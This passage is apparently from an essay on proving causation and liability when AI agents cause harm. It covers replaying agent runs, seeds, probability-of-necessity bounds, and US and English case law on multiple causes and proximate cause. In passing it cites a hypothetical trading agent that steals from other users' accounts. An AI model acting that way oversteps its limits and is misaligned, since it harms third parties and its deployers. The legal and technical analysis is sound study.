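For 354 of those 555 repairs, which covered arithmetic, web research and medical questions, a model predicted the outcome and the agents were not re-run. The method did re-run the programming tasks, where it could execute the corrected code. A predicted outcome is another judgement from reading, so an expert who relies on the method should find out whether a result was predicted or came from a re-run.

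Counting any success among three attempts can also make an irrelevant step appear responsible by chance. Suppose a correction does nothing, but the agent has a 10% chance of recovering whenever it continues from that step. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%, so more than a quarter of such steps would appear responsible. Canale and Soulis correct for this by comparing the correction with the original action. They also discarded 40 of 143 candidate runs because the outcome changed too often when they replayed the original action.

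An engineer can use any correction that prevents the harm. For a court, a successful correction establishes only that some different act would have prevented it. If that act was telephoning the supplier, and the company that provided the agent had no duty to make it do that, the investigator has to run the test again with the act that the company's duty did require.

### Restoring the right state

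All of these methods assume that the restored run starts in the same state the real run had reached. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. They saved 24 states part-way through runs, restored each one and compared what followed with the live run. The saved and restored copies had identical hashes, which are short codes that change if any of the stored data changes.

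When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored run differed from the live one in 9 of the 24 states. When they failed 20% of the time, it differed in 20 states. The snapshots didn't record the run's position in its sequence of random numbers. A starting number, the seed, determines that whole sequence. The live run had already used part of it, but the restored run started it again and so had different tool failures. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position, all 24 states matched at both failure rates. Rebuilding each state by repeating the recorded steps from the beginning also worked, because that used up the same random numbers.

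Two checks an investigator might reasonably rely on would have missed the error. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with each other in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position. The final results also matched the live run every time, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. In other deployments, such an error could affect the harm. Under rule (c), for example, a failed call that delayed A's approval by half a second would let B's approval arrive first and trigger the payment.

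The safe way to check restoration is to restore the state, change nothing and compare the continuation with the original run step by step. Canale and Soulis do this for the run-up to each intervention, repeating every recorded action and confirming that every response matches byte for byte. Without this check, a failed restoration can go unnoticed. In another environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the versions it held in memory and showed no error message.

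To re-run a multi-agent deployment, the investigator needs to restore the shared files and databases, the messages in transit and each agent's own history, all from the same moment. If several agents draw from one sequence of random numbers, the order in which they run affects which numbers each receives. An agent's decision can also depend on the sender of a message as well as its text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers moved the same false claim between a model's own reasoning and messages from a user, a tool or its memory, and the rate at which models explicitly corrected it rose by 23 to 93 points. A replay that pastes another agent's message into the agent's own notes may therefore produce a different decision, even if the wording is unchanged.

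The investigator also has to restore the system to a point before the act being tested. Suppose A's approval went to both the payment agent and the invoice database. Deleting it only from the payment agent's messages creates a situation that could not have arisen, in which the database records an approval that A never gave. Restarting from just before A's verdict lets all the verdict's effects change together.

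Finally, the re-runs must not use live tools, or each of several hundred runs could send another $40,000. Recorded tool replies can replace the live tools only while the agents make the same requests as before. Once a changed verdict leads an agent to make a new request, the investigator needs a working copy of the system to answer it.

### Why a hosted model may not repeat itself

Many agents run on models that a provider hosts, and these models may produce different outputs from the same input. One reason is that models usually choose each token, a word or part of a word, at random according to the probabilities they compute. A user can often reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the model chooses the most probable token each time. Shah points out that some current models do not accept a temperature setting, and that hosted models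 vary even at zero.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions inside the model. Usually this makes no visible difference. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

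Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four calls they could compare reproduced its original output. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls did. Four calls is a small sample, and the hosting service may have ignored the seed. Still, the contrast agrees with Shah's observation that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed replays exactly.

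When the model is hosted, an investigator can still compare how often the harm occurs with and without the act, because the restored system only has to behave like the original on average, not token for token. The operator can check that it does before any incident by running test tasks both straight through and from restored states, to confirm that the rates agree within a margin chosen in advance. Neither approach helps if the provider has since changed or withdrawn the model.

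### From harm rates to the probability of necessity

Suppose the company has one checking agent, A, and a payment agent that runs on a language model. A approves the fraudulent invoice and the payment agent pays it. The lawyers agree that a careful checking agent would have asked someone to phone the supplier. The investigator restores the deployment to just before A's verdict and runs it 200 times with the approval and 200 times with the request for a call. The payment agent pays the invoice in 80 of the runs with the approval. It also pays in 30 of the runs with the request, because it sometimes ignores the request.

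The harm rates are therefore 0.40 and 0.15, but the court is asking about the one payment that was actually made. It needs the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the money would not have gone out if A had asked for the call, given that A approved and the money did go out. This is the probability that the approval passes the but-for test.

To see what the runs reveal about it, imagine fixing in advance every chance event that could follow A's verdict. Each way those events could turn out belongs to one row of this table:

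| If A approves | If A asks for a call | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | Paid | a |
| Paid | Not paid | b |
| Not paid | Paid | c |
| Not paid | Not paid | d |

The runs with the approval show that a + b = 0.40, and the runs with the request show that a + c = 0.15. Since the payment happened, the real case is in row a or row b, and the probability of necessity is b/(a + b). No single run can include both verdicts, so the experiment doesn't reveal a and b separately. But a cannot be more than 0.15, so b must be at least 0.25, and the probability of necessity is at least

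(0.40 − 0.15)/0.40 = 0.625.

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived bounds of this kind in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). If p₁ is the harm rate under the recorded act and p₀ is the rate under the alternative, the probability of necessity is at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, or zero if that is negative, and at most (1 − p₀)/p₁, or one if that exceeds one. The upper bound follows from the same table because b + d = 1 − p₀, so b cannot exceed 1 − p₀. These formulas assume that nothing missing from the restored state influenced both A's verdict and what happened afterwards. An unrecorded network fault that affected both agents would violate this assumption.

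If the payment goes out in 50 rather than 30 of the runs with the request, then p₀ = 0.25 and the lower bound is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.40 = 0.375. The upper bound is still 1. The harm rates are then not enough to determine whether the approval was a but-for cause on the balance of probabilities.

### The doubling-of-risk rule

The lower bound exceeds one half exactly when p₁ is more than twice p₀. This is the arithmetic behind the doubling rule that American courts use in cases about toxic substances. The approval multiplied the risk of payment by 0.40/0.15 = 2.7 in the first set of runs and by 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 in the second.

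An act that more than doubled the risk was probably a but-for cause, but an act that did not may still have been one. The figure of 0.375 is a minimum, and it equals the actual probability only if c = 0, meaning that asking for a call never leads to a payment that an approval would have avoided. The earlier comparison of certified and uncertified checking agents needed the same assumption. It is often doubtful for language models, because a longer message can distract the payment agent or start a conversation that ends in payment. A claimant who has to prove causation may still lose with a lower bound of 0.375, but the defendant's expert should not tell the court that there is a 62.5% chance the approval made no difference.

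When the harm was likely anyway, harm rates alone can be enough to show that the defendant's action was probably not a but-for cause. If 90% of runs with the approval and 60% of runs with the request end in payment, the probability of necessity is between 0.30/0.90 = 33% and 0.40/0.90 = 44%. Both bounds are below 50%, so the approval was probably not a but-for cause, whatever c is.

These calculations treat the measured rates as exact, but 200 runs of each kind only give estimates. With 80 and 30 payments, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the lower bound runs from 0.46 to 0.74, which includes values below one half. If 800 runs of each kind gave the same rates, the interval would be about 0.55 to 0.69. Civil courts do not require 95% confidence, but an opposing expert will notice the interval, and extra runs usually cost little compared with the dispute. Extra runs would not resolve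 the case with 50 payments, because they would measure the lower bound of 0.375 more precisely without closing the gap between it and 1.

Replay gives evidence more specific to the incident than the studies used in toxic-substance cases, which compare groups of different people. All 400 runs start from the same invoice, instructions and database as the incident. However, they still average over the possible outcomes of chance events, and more detailed records can sometimes show which outcomes actually occurred.

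### What recorded randomness adds

If the investigator can give two runs the same random numbers, they can see what happens with and without the act under the same luck. This reveals which row of the table each pair of runs belongs to. Suppose 200 such pairs give these results in the case that was still open:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Paid either way | 35 |
| Paid only with the approval | 45 |
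| Paid only with the request for a call | 15 |
| Not paid either way | 105 |

The totals are the same as before, with 80 payments after an approval and 50 after a request. But the probability of necessity is now 45/80 = 56%, so the approval was more likely than not necessary for the payment. If the log also contains the random numbers from the day itself, the investigator needs only one pair of runs to show whether this particular payment would have gone out without the approval.

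*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find out what a model would have written after a different input. A model can choose a token by adding a random number from a suitable distribution to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and picking the highest total. This selects each candidate with the probability the model assigned it. For the different input, the method computes the new probabilities and adds the same random numbers as before.

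In a simplified example, the payment agent chooses between two tokens, "pay" and "hold". After an approval, their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 (natural logarithms −0.51 and −0.92). After a request for a call, they are 0.1 and 0.9 (natural logarithms −2.30 and −0.11).

| Random numbers (pay, hold) | Totals after approval | Totals after request | Would it have paid anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.3 | 0.49, −0.62: pay | −1.30, 0.19: hold | No |
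| 3.0, 0.3 | 2.49, −0.62: pay | 0.70, 0.19: pay | Yes |

In both rows, the agent pays after the approval and the probabilities are the same. Only the recorded random numbers show whether the agent would have paid without the approval.

The answer depends on how the software uses those numbers. Another common method draws one number between 0 and 1, then goes down the list of tokens, adding up their probabilities, and picks the token at which the total passes the number. If the number is 0.05, the agent pays after the approval. After the request, it pays if "pay" is first on the list, since 0.05 is less than 0.1, but holds if the software puts the most probable token first. The two orderings lead to different actions even though the probabilities are the same, which is the obstacle Triantafyllou and Radanovic encountered in their card games. An investigator should use the deployment's own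 sampling code and settings, because re-running the agent with a different method tests a different program, even if the probabilities are the same.

Keeping the random numbers aligned is also difficult over a long run. If the request for a call is ten tokens longer than the approval, every later choice may use a number that originally belonged to a different choice. Giving each agent and each step its own sequence of random numbers prevents the shift from spreading between steps. But once the two conversations have moved on to different subjects, they are no longer comparable, and reusing the same numbers means little. Most customers of hosted models do not receive the random numbers, so the bounds from repeated runs are often the most that replay can give them.

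## What courts accept when a harm has several causes

When either of two approvals would have released the $40,000 (rule (b)), re-running the agents can only confirm that the money would still have been released without one of them. The court still has to decide whether both suppliers therefore escape liability, a result that judges in the United States and England have rejected in similar cases. But their exceptions to the but-for test are narrower than the formal definitions of actual cause, and some depend on who was at fault.

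### Two fires

The leading American example is *Anderson v. Minneapolis St.P. & S.St. M. R.R. Co*, which Casebriefs summarises. Anderson alleged that a railway's locomotive started a fire in a bog near his land in August 1918. On his account, it smouldered until 12 October, then flared up and burned his property shortly before one of that day's great forest fires arrived. The railway blamed other fires of unknown origin. If the fires had merged and either alone would have destroyed the property, neither was a but-for cause. The Supreme Court of Minnesota held in 1920 that the railway was still liable if its fire was a material factor in the damage, even if nobody was to blame for the other fire.

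Section 27 of the *Restatement (Third)* adopts this result. When several acts occur and each alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. Under rule (b), A's approval would have been a but-for cause if B had rejected the invoice, and B's would have been if A had rejected it, so both count. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court quotes the Restatement's reason in *Doull v. Foster* (2021), which is that a defendant whose conduct was fully capable of causing the harm should not escape liability because another sufficient cause was also present.

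A comment to § 27 extends the rule to causal sets, which are groups of conditions that together were enough for the harm. In the comment's example, three people independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls off. Any two of them could have moved the car, but one alone could not. Each person counts as a cause because each was a necessary part of a pair that was enough to move it. This is essentially the NESS test, and it covers the vote in which five of seven agents approve a payment that needs four approvals.

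Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objected that causal sets let courts find causation when the defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. This is true of the car example. The disagreement is over whether someone who helped push the car should escape liability because one more person pushed than was needed.

The Petrie-Flom Center (2022) described the theory of multiple sufficient causes as seldom used and reported that critics were urging the American Law Institute to drop it. The theory may be more useful in cases involving AI agents. Two unrelated fires rarely arrive together, but companies deliberately install redundant checking agents, and agents that share a model may well make the same mistake about the same invoice.

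### Why Massachusetts dropped "substantial factor"

The first two Restatements handled the two-fires problem by treating each fire as a "substantial factor" in the harm. They also used the phrase in ordinary negligence cases, where the conduct usually still had to be a but-for cause. Using the phrase both ways caused confusion, and some courts began to apply "substantial factor" instead of the but-for test whenever a harm had several possible causes.

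*Doull v. Foster* shows why the choice of test can matter. Laura Doull saw a nurse practitioner, Anna Foster, three times in spring 2011 for shortness of breath, which Foster attributed to Doull's asthma and allergies. In May a hospital found blood clots in Doull's lungs, and in 2015 she died of complications from the resulting disease. The jury found that Foster had negligently missed the clots but that her negligence had not caused the harm. A defence expert had testified that the disease was already too established for a diagnosis that spring to have made a difference. Doull's family argued that the judge should have used the substantial-factor test because they had alleged several causes.

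The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected this argument, which it thought rested partly on the mistaken belief that a harm can have only one but-for cause. It also considered the substantial-factor test both too strict and too lenient. A jury might excuse conduct that was necessary for the harm because the conduct seemed too minor to be "substantial", or it might be so struck by serious carelessness that it never considered whether the carelessness made a difference. The second danger applies to the supplier that deployed an uncertified checking agent, because the breach looks bad even if the certified version would have approved the same invoice.

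The court kept an exception for multiple sufficient causes but dropped the phrase "substantial factor" from that exception too. It left toxic-substance cases outside the change (Creedon and Gazda, *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor*, 2021). The state's model jury instruction, *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), now gives the example of two campers who each carelessly leave a fire burning. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire alone would have destroyed. Jurors can find causation in such cases if each cause was sufficient without the other and both were operating when the harm occurred.

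This wording covers rule (b) but not the vote, because one approval is not sufficient when the payment needs four. Causal sets may not cover the vote in Massachusetts either, because the court treated them as an optional way of thinking about but-for causes, not as a separate test. The court also quoted the US Supreme Court's remark that conduct which is neither necessary nor sufficient cannot, strictly speaking, have caused the outcome. The supplier of one of the five approving agents therefore has a reasonable argument in Massachusetts that its agent was not a cause.

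### Twenty people and a bus

The UK Supreme Court took a different view of such cases in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd*. Some of the policies covered business losses that followed a case of disease within 25 miles of the premises. The insurers argued that the local cases of Covid-19 made no difference, because the government would have imposed the same national restrictions without them. This was probably true for any one area.

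Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt replied with an example adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the bus's destruction. They reasoned similarly about company directors who vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough. The vote among seven agents has the same structure. The formal tests give the same result as the judges' reasoning. If the bus needed 14 people, any seven could have saved it by not pushing, so each push is part of a cause under the modified definition.

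The insurers also argued that the court should weigh the cases inside the 25-mile radius against all those outside it. The judges refused because the restrictions had an indivisible effect on each business, and because the policies gave no basis for deciding whether local cases had to make up 50%, 40% or 30% of the total.

*Arch* concerned what insurance contracts covered, so it doesn't settle the question for negligence claims. The judges said that whether one of very many contributing events counts as a cause depends on the context. They disagreed with Richard Wright, who devised the NESS test, to the extent that he treated causation as purely a question of fact. Wright had argued that a teaspoon of water contributes to the flood it joins, but that the person who added it should not be liable. An expert who reports a NESS result to an English court should therefore not present it as conclusive.

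### The UK Legal Statement and material contribution

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms (July 2026) considers how English negligence law deals with collective causes. According to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs the Taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it. The Statement is not binding, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

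The final version added a discussion of "material contribution to damage". Mishcon de Reya explains that this doctrine applies when several parties each breach a duty of care and contribute to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. The claimant can then succeed by showing that a party's breach probably made a material contribution. According to Mandagere, the doctrine applies only if there are multiple wrongdoers and the harm would not have happened without their combined conduct. The Taskforce saw no reason in principle why the doctrine could not apply to AI. It dealt separately with the *Fairchild* rule, which covers cases where science cannot identify the source of the harm.

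Mishcon de Reya and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) both report that the Supreme Court has recently endorsed the doctrine as a general principle, though neither names the decision. A lawyer relying on that endorsement should check whether it came in a negligence case, given the limits of *Arch*.

*New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run entirely by people and the other using an AI system. Both negligently discharge the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. The AI system makes no difference to the causal analysis.

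But with only two equal discharges, one of the simpler rules always applies. Suppose the threshold is 100 units:

- If each plant discharges 60, the harm needs both discharges, so each is an ordinary but-for cause, as under rule (a).
- If each discharges 120, either is sufficient, as under rule (b).
- If a third plant also discharges 60, any two are enough, and no single discharge is necessary or sufficient.

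Only the last case fits Mishcon de Reya's description of the doctrine. The second case also leaves the claimant without a but-for cause, and it would be strange if the claimant had a weaker claim because each plant had discharged more. Similarly, the judges in *Arch* thought that if two hunters simultaneously fire fatal shots at a hiker, it would contradict common sense to conclude that neither shot caused the death.

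According to LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025), the Court of Appeal held in that case that material contribution is not a substitute for the but-for test. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), a worker claimed that exposure to an industrial solvent had contributed to his Parkinson's disease. As ICLR, a publisher of law reports, records, the Court of Appeal accepted that a party who materially contributes to an indivisible injury is liable for all of it. The claim still failed, because the evidence did not show that the solvent had contributed. A claimant may not have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the breach, but must prove that the breach contributed to it. In the vote, the claimant would have to show that the payment agent received the approval and counted it.

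### The legal rules beside the formal tests

The table compares which approvals count as causes. It assumes that every approval involved a breach by a different supplier. The English entries after the first row are predictions, because the courts have not decided such a case involving AI agents.

| Case | Formal actual-cause tests | Restatement § 27 and its comment | Massachusetts after *Doull* | England |
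|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Both approvals needed | Each | Each, as a but-for cause | Each, as a but-for cause | Each, as a but-for cause |
| (b) Either approval enough | Each, alone or as part of the pair | Each | Each | Probably each |
| (c) First approval triggers payment | A's only | A's only | Probably A's only | Probably A's only |
| Five of seven approve, four needed | Each of the five, alone or as part of a cause | Each of the five | Doubtful for any of them | Probably each of the five |

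Rule (c) is harder for courts to apply than it looks in the table. B's approval arrived before the money left, but the payment agent ignored it, so it was not "operating" in the sense of the Massachusetts instruction. That clears B's supplier. Read literally, the instruction would also clear A's supplier. A's approval fails the but-for test because B's would have triggered the payment anyway, and the exception to that test requires two operating causes. A court is unlikely to clear both suppliers. It would more likely treat A's approval as the cause, as many juries would treat the fire that reached the house first.

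### When the other cause was innocent

The formal tests give the same answer whether or not anyone was at fault, because their equations have no variable for fault, but courts may not. Sebok (2024) describes § 27 as firmly following *Anderson* in imposing liability whether both causes were wrongful or one was innocent. Wisconsin's Supreme Court was less strict in *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927). It held a railway liable when its fire merged with another of human origin, but was willing to excuse a wrongdoer whose fire had joined one started by lightning.

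A serious argument supports Wisconsin's position. If lightning would have destroyed the house anyway, damages would leave the owner better off than if the railway had been careful, because the owner would then have had the same loss and nobody to sue. With two careless railways, the owner would have kept the house if both had been careful. The opposing argument is that the careless railway did help to burn the house down and doesn't deserve to escape liability because of a chance lightning strike.

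This matters for AI agents because an agent can make a mistake even though its supplier took reasonable care. Suppose that under rule (b) A's supplier was careless, while B's supplier tested its agent properly and B approved the invoice anyway. Under § 27, A's supplier is still a factual cause of the loss. Material contribution, as Mandagere describes it, does not apply because there is only one wrongdoer. If the court then returns to the but-for test, A's supplier is not liable because B would have approved the payment anyway, and B's supplier is not liable because it breached no duty. The company recovers nothing, and A's supplier benefits from the care that B's supplier took.

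An English court might not go this far. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), the source of the doctrine, much of the dust that damaged a worker's lungs came from a process in which his employer had breached no duty. The employer was still liable because of the dust it should have prevented. But that disease develops as dust accumulates, so the extra dust plausibly made it worse, whereas a second approval does not make a payment larger.

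CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* reports that the High Court struck out 23 claims over fatal Covid-19 infections in care and nursing homes. Residents could have been exposed through several sources, some innocent and some not, and the judge held that the claims had no real prospect of success under either material contribution or *Fairchild*.

### One firm or several

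A court examines a party's breach, which may affect several agents. A supplier that gave both A and B the same untested instructions was a but-for cause of the payment under rule (b). In the vote among seven agents, suppose one supplier carelessly instructed three of the five that approved, and all three would have rejected the payment with careful instructions. Only two approvals would then have remained, so the supplier's breach is an ordinary but-for cause. The other two approving agents came from different suppliers, and neither of those suppliers alone made a difference. An investigator should therefore group the agents by the party responsible for them before considering any exception to the but-for test.

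The same reasoning applies when one firm runs every agent but makes a separate mistake with each. In *Farrell v. Minneapolis & R. R. Ry. Co* (1913), where two fires had joined, the Supreme Court of Minnesota thought a railway would clearly be liable if it had caused both fires, or if it had started one and negligently let the other escape. A firm that carelessly configured agent A and carelessly failed to test agent B cannot defend either mistake by pointing to the other. If the firm was careless only about A, a court again faces the problem of an innocent second cause.

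When several firms are involved, the claimant may have a choice of defendants. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain that if a hospital must compensate a patient for a defective diagnostic tool because it cannot delegate its duty, it can seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The developer must be liable to the patient for the same damage, so the hospital may have to prove that the developer's breach helped cause it, even though the patient did not have to. That could be difficult with highly autonomous agents. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold their providers liable without developing the existing law.

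In *URS v BDW*, the UK Supreme Court held that a housing developer that had paid to repair defective buildings could seek a contribution from others who were liable, even without a judgment, a settlement or a formal claim against it (Debevoise, *UKSC Confirms Recoverability of Voluntary Remediation Costs and Contribution Rights*, 2025). A company that promptly compensates its customers after an AI agent's mistake may therefore be able to recover part of the cost from a supplier. It should preserve its logs when it pays, because the dispute with the supplier may come much later.

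### How courts divide the damages

Courts first separate any losses that had different causes. If A alone caused a $10,000 payment and both agents caused another for $30,000, B's supplier owes nothing for the first payment, however careless the supplier was. The parties then have to share the $30,000 loss, which can't be divided by cause. Under the 1978 Act, an English court awards a contribution that is just and equitable in view of each party's responsibility for the damage. It considers how blameworthy each party was and how strongly its conduct contributed to the damage. The American Law Institute's separate Restatement volume on apportionment likewise lists the nature of the conduct and the strength of its causal connection to the harm as factors.

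A claimant's own fault can also reduce the damages. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce thinks this is more likely in commercial cases, such as when a user ignores a supplier's warnings or doesn't intervene when errors first appear.

Suppose that both suppliers are liable for the $40,000 under rule (b). A's supplier knew from its own tests that A skipped the comparison of bank details, while B's supplier made a less serious mistake. The company had ignored a warning about changed bank accounts. A court might hold the company responsible for 20% of the loss and divide the remaining $32,000 between the suppliers in the proportion 70 to 30:

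| Basis for dividing the loss | Company bears | A's supplier pays | B's supplier pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Shapley shares for the two approvals | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Responsibility, including the company's | $8,000 | $22,400 | $9,600 |
| The same, but B's supplier is insolvent and each supplier is liable for the whole $32,000 | $8,000 | $32,000 | $0 |
| The same, but B's supplier is insolvent and each supplier is liable only for its own share | $17,600 | $22,400 | $0 |

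The third row follows the English rule for indivisible harm. American states differ, and some use the rule in the last row, which makes the claimant bear the insolvent supplier's share. The causal facts are the same in every row. An expert's calculation of causal shares can help the court assess how much each agent contributed, but it cannot replace evidence of what each firm knew and how it responded.

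When one of two sufficient causes was innocent, American law treats causation and the amount owed as separate questions. Sebok's *Damages* explains that § 27 of the Restatement makes the wrongdoer a cause, and thus only potentially liable, and leaves the division of liability to a later part. Under § 12 of the volume on remedies, two wrongdoers whose acts simultaneously cause a harm are both liable for all or part of the damages. That section deals separately with a wrongful cause that coincides with an innocent one, so a finding against A's supplier under § 27 would not by itself determine what the supplier owes.

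Contracts can change these results. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect them to be the most important source of liability rules in most commercial AI supply chains. A cap in A's contract might limit what A's supplier pays the company to $5,000, whatever share a court would otherwise have chosen. The cap would not normally bind someone who never agreed to it, such as a customer whose money the agents sent to the fraudster.

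## Proximate cause and how far liability reaches

Contracts can limit what a supplier pays, and the law sets its own limit through proximate cause, which can excuse a careless party from liability for harm it factually caused. The Court of Appeals of Iowa (2022) described proximate cause as a policy determination.

### Harm within the risk

Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third)* limits liability to physical harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Day on Torts' *A New Way of Looking at Duty and Causation* quotes the Supreme Court of Iowa's account of this "risk standard", which is meant to prevent unjustified liability. To apply it, a court lists the harms a careful person would have guarded against and asks whether the actual harm is among them.

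Iowa adopted the standard in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (Hecht, 2009). Wind had blown a trampoline from a yard onto a gravel road, where it caused a motorist to crash. The trial judge ruled for the trampoline's owners without a trial. The state supreme court reversed because a jury could think that one reason to secure a trampoline is to keep it out of the road.

Suppose a supplier is required to wait until its invoice-checking agent is certified to detect fraud, but deploys it a week early. During that week, the agent approves a fraudulent $40,000 invoice that the certified version would have rejected. A flood at the data centre also destroys company records stored with the agent, which cost $15,000 to replace. Neither loss would have happened if the supplier had waited. But the supplier had to wait because of the risk of fraud, so under the risk standard it is liable only for the $40,000.

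Section 29 covers physical harm, so it doesn't strictly apply to a lost payment. American courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases, and the supplier could argue that it owed no duty to prevent such a loss. If that argument failed, a court would probably ask a similar question about risk.

A structural causal model can't distinguish the two losses. Let D be 1 if the supplier deploys the agent early, F be 1 if the fraudster sends the invoice, and W be 1 if the data centre floods. The company loses the $40,000 if min(D, F) = 1 and the records if min(D, W) = 1. All three variables were 1, so the early deployment is a but-for cause of both losses, and the two equations have the same form. The losses differ in how they relate to the purpose of the certificate, and the model has no variable for that purpose.

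An expert could add a variable for whether the agent had authority to approve $40,000. But if the software did not enforce the limit, changing that variable would change nothing downstream, so the lack of authority would count as irrelevant in the model even though a court might consider it decisive. Foreseeability raises the same problem. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame takes account of what a party knew, but it sets no point at which liability stops. An expert can therefore report which acts were causes, but should leave proximate cause to the lawyers.

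### The type of harm and the way it happened

Since *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the English rule of remoteness has made a negligent party liable only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable. In that case, oil from a ship in Sydney Harbour caught fire and burned a wharf, but the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, so they were not liable for the fire.

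A defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if the way it happened was unforeseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went exploring, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability.

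*Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964) reached the opposite result. A cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid, and a then-unknown chemical reaction threw the liquid over a worker. Burns from a splash were foreseeable, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and held the employer not liable. Liability can therefore depend on how broadly the court describes the harm.

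The IMDA working group in Singapore discussed a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The firm deploying it might not foresee theft, but would foresee financial loss from bad trades. On one view, the firm is liable because financial loss is the type of harm and theft is only the manner in which it occurred. The group acknowledged that this distinction can be subtle. "Financial loss" seems too broad here, because it covers almost every commercial harm, and the people the agent stole from had not agreed to take any trading risk. *Bar Owners Take One on the Chin*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, explains that under Iowa's version of the risk standard, the jury decides whether the type of harm was foreseeable.

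The extent of an injury need not be foreseeable either. The casebook chapter *Proximate Cause* describes the American "eggshell plaintiff" rule, under which a defendant who injures someone is liable for the whole injury, even if the person was unusually vulnerable. If a careless supplier of a medical AI agent is liable for a wrong dose, it is also liable for any extra harm the dose caused because the patient had a rare condition. Contract claims, however, cover only losses that the parties could reasonably have contemplated.

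English law can also exclude a foreseeable harm because the defendant's duty did not cover it. In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), a doctor carelessly reassured a woman that she did not carry the gene for haemophilia. Her son was born with haemophilia and, by coincidence, autism. With correct advice she would have ended the pregnancy, so the mistake was a but-for cause of the costs of both conditions. The UK Supreme Court awarded only the costs of haemophilia, because that was the risk she had consulted the doctor about. A claim for the flooded records would probably fail for the same reason.

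### When somebody else acts in between

Section 34 of the *Restatement (Third)* applies the risk standard to cases where an independent act or a force of nature also helped cause the harm. The court asks whether that harm was still one of the reasons for taking care. In *Hill v. Damm*, the Iowa Court of Appeals (Doyle, 2011) considered a claim against a bus company after a 13-year-old girl got off at the wrong stop and was murdered. The trial judge had ruled that the murder was outside the risk the company created. The appeal court ordered a new trial because, according to Midpage's summary, reasonable people could disagree on this, so a jury had to decide.

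English lawyers ask whether the later act broke the chain of causation. A deliberate and informed human choice often does. In a non-binding statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares a developer whose AI is misused with a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers may commit crimes but is not generally liable for them. By contrast, the taskforce concludes that the developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Much depends on the system's capabilities and on how closely somebody supervised it, or should have.

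Mandagere reports that the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI with a child. A child's act, even a deliberate one, usually does not break the chain of causation. *Hughes* fits this comparison because the boys chose to play with the lamp and the workers' employer was still liable.

In *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), its response to the draft, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers agreed that a model's outputs are neither natural events nor human acts. It warned that injured people might have nobody to sue if behaviour the system had learned could break the chain of causation.

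The comparison with a child is a good reason why an AI agent's choice alone should not end liability, but it does not identify who is responsible for the agent. An agent may have no single supervisor comparable to a child's teacher at school, because a model developer, a supplier and a deployer may each control part of its behaviour. People also know roughly how children behave, whereas a newly released agent may have no track record.

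### Whether known unpredictability is enough

The Singapore group disagreed about how far this foresight extends. Some members argued that everyone knows AI agents behave unexpectedly, so those who build, deploy or use them might be taken to have foreseen and accepted the risk, for example when they choose to give an agent a web browser. But the group also recognised that agents may cause types of harm nobody could foresee, and that whether anyone should pay for such harm is a question of policy.

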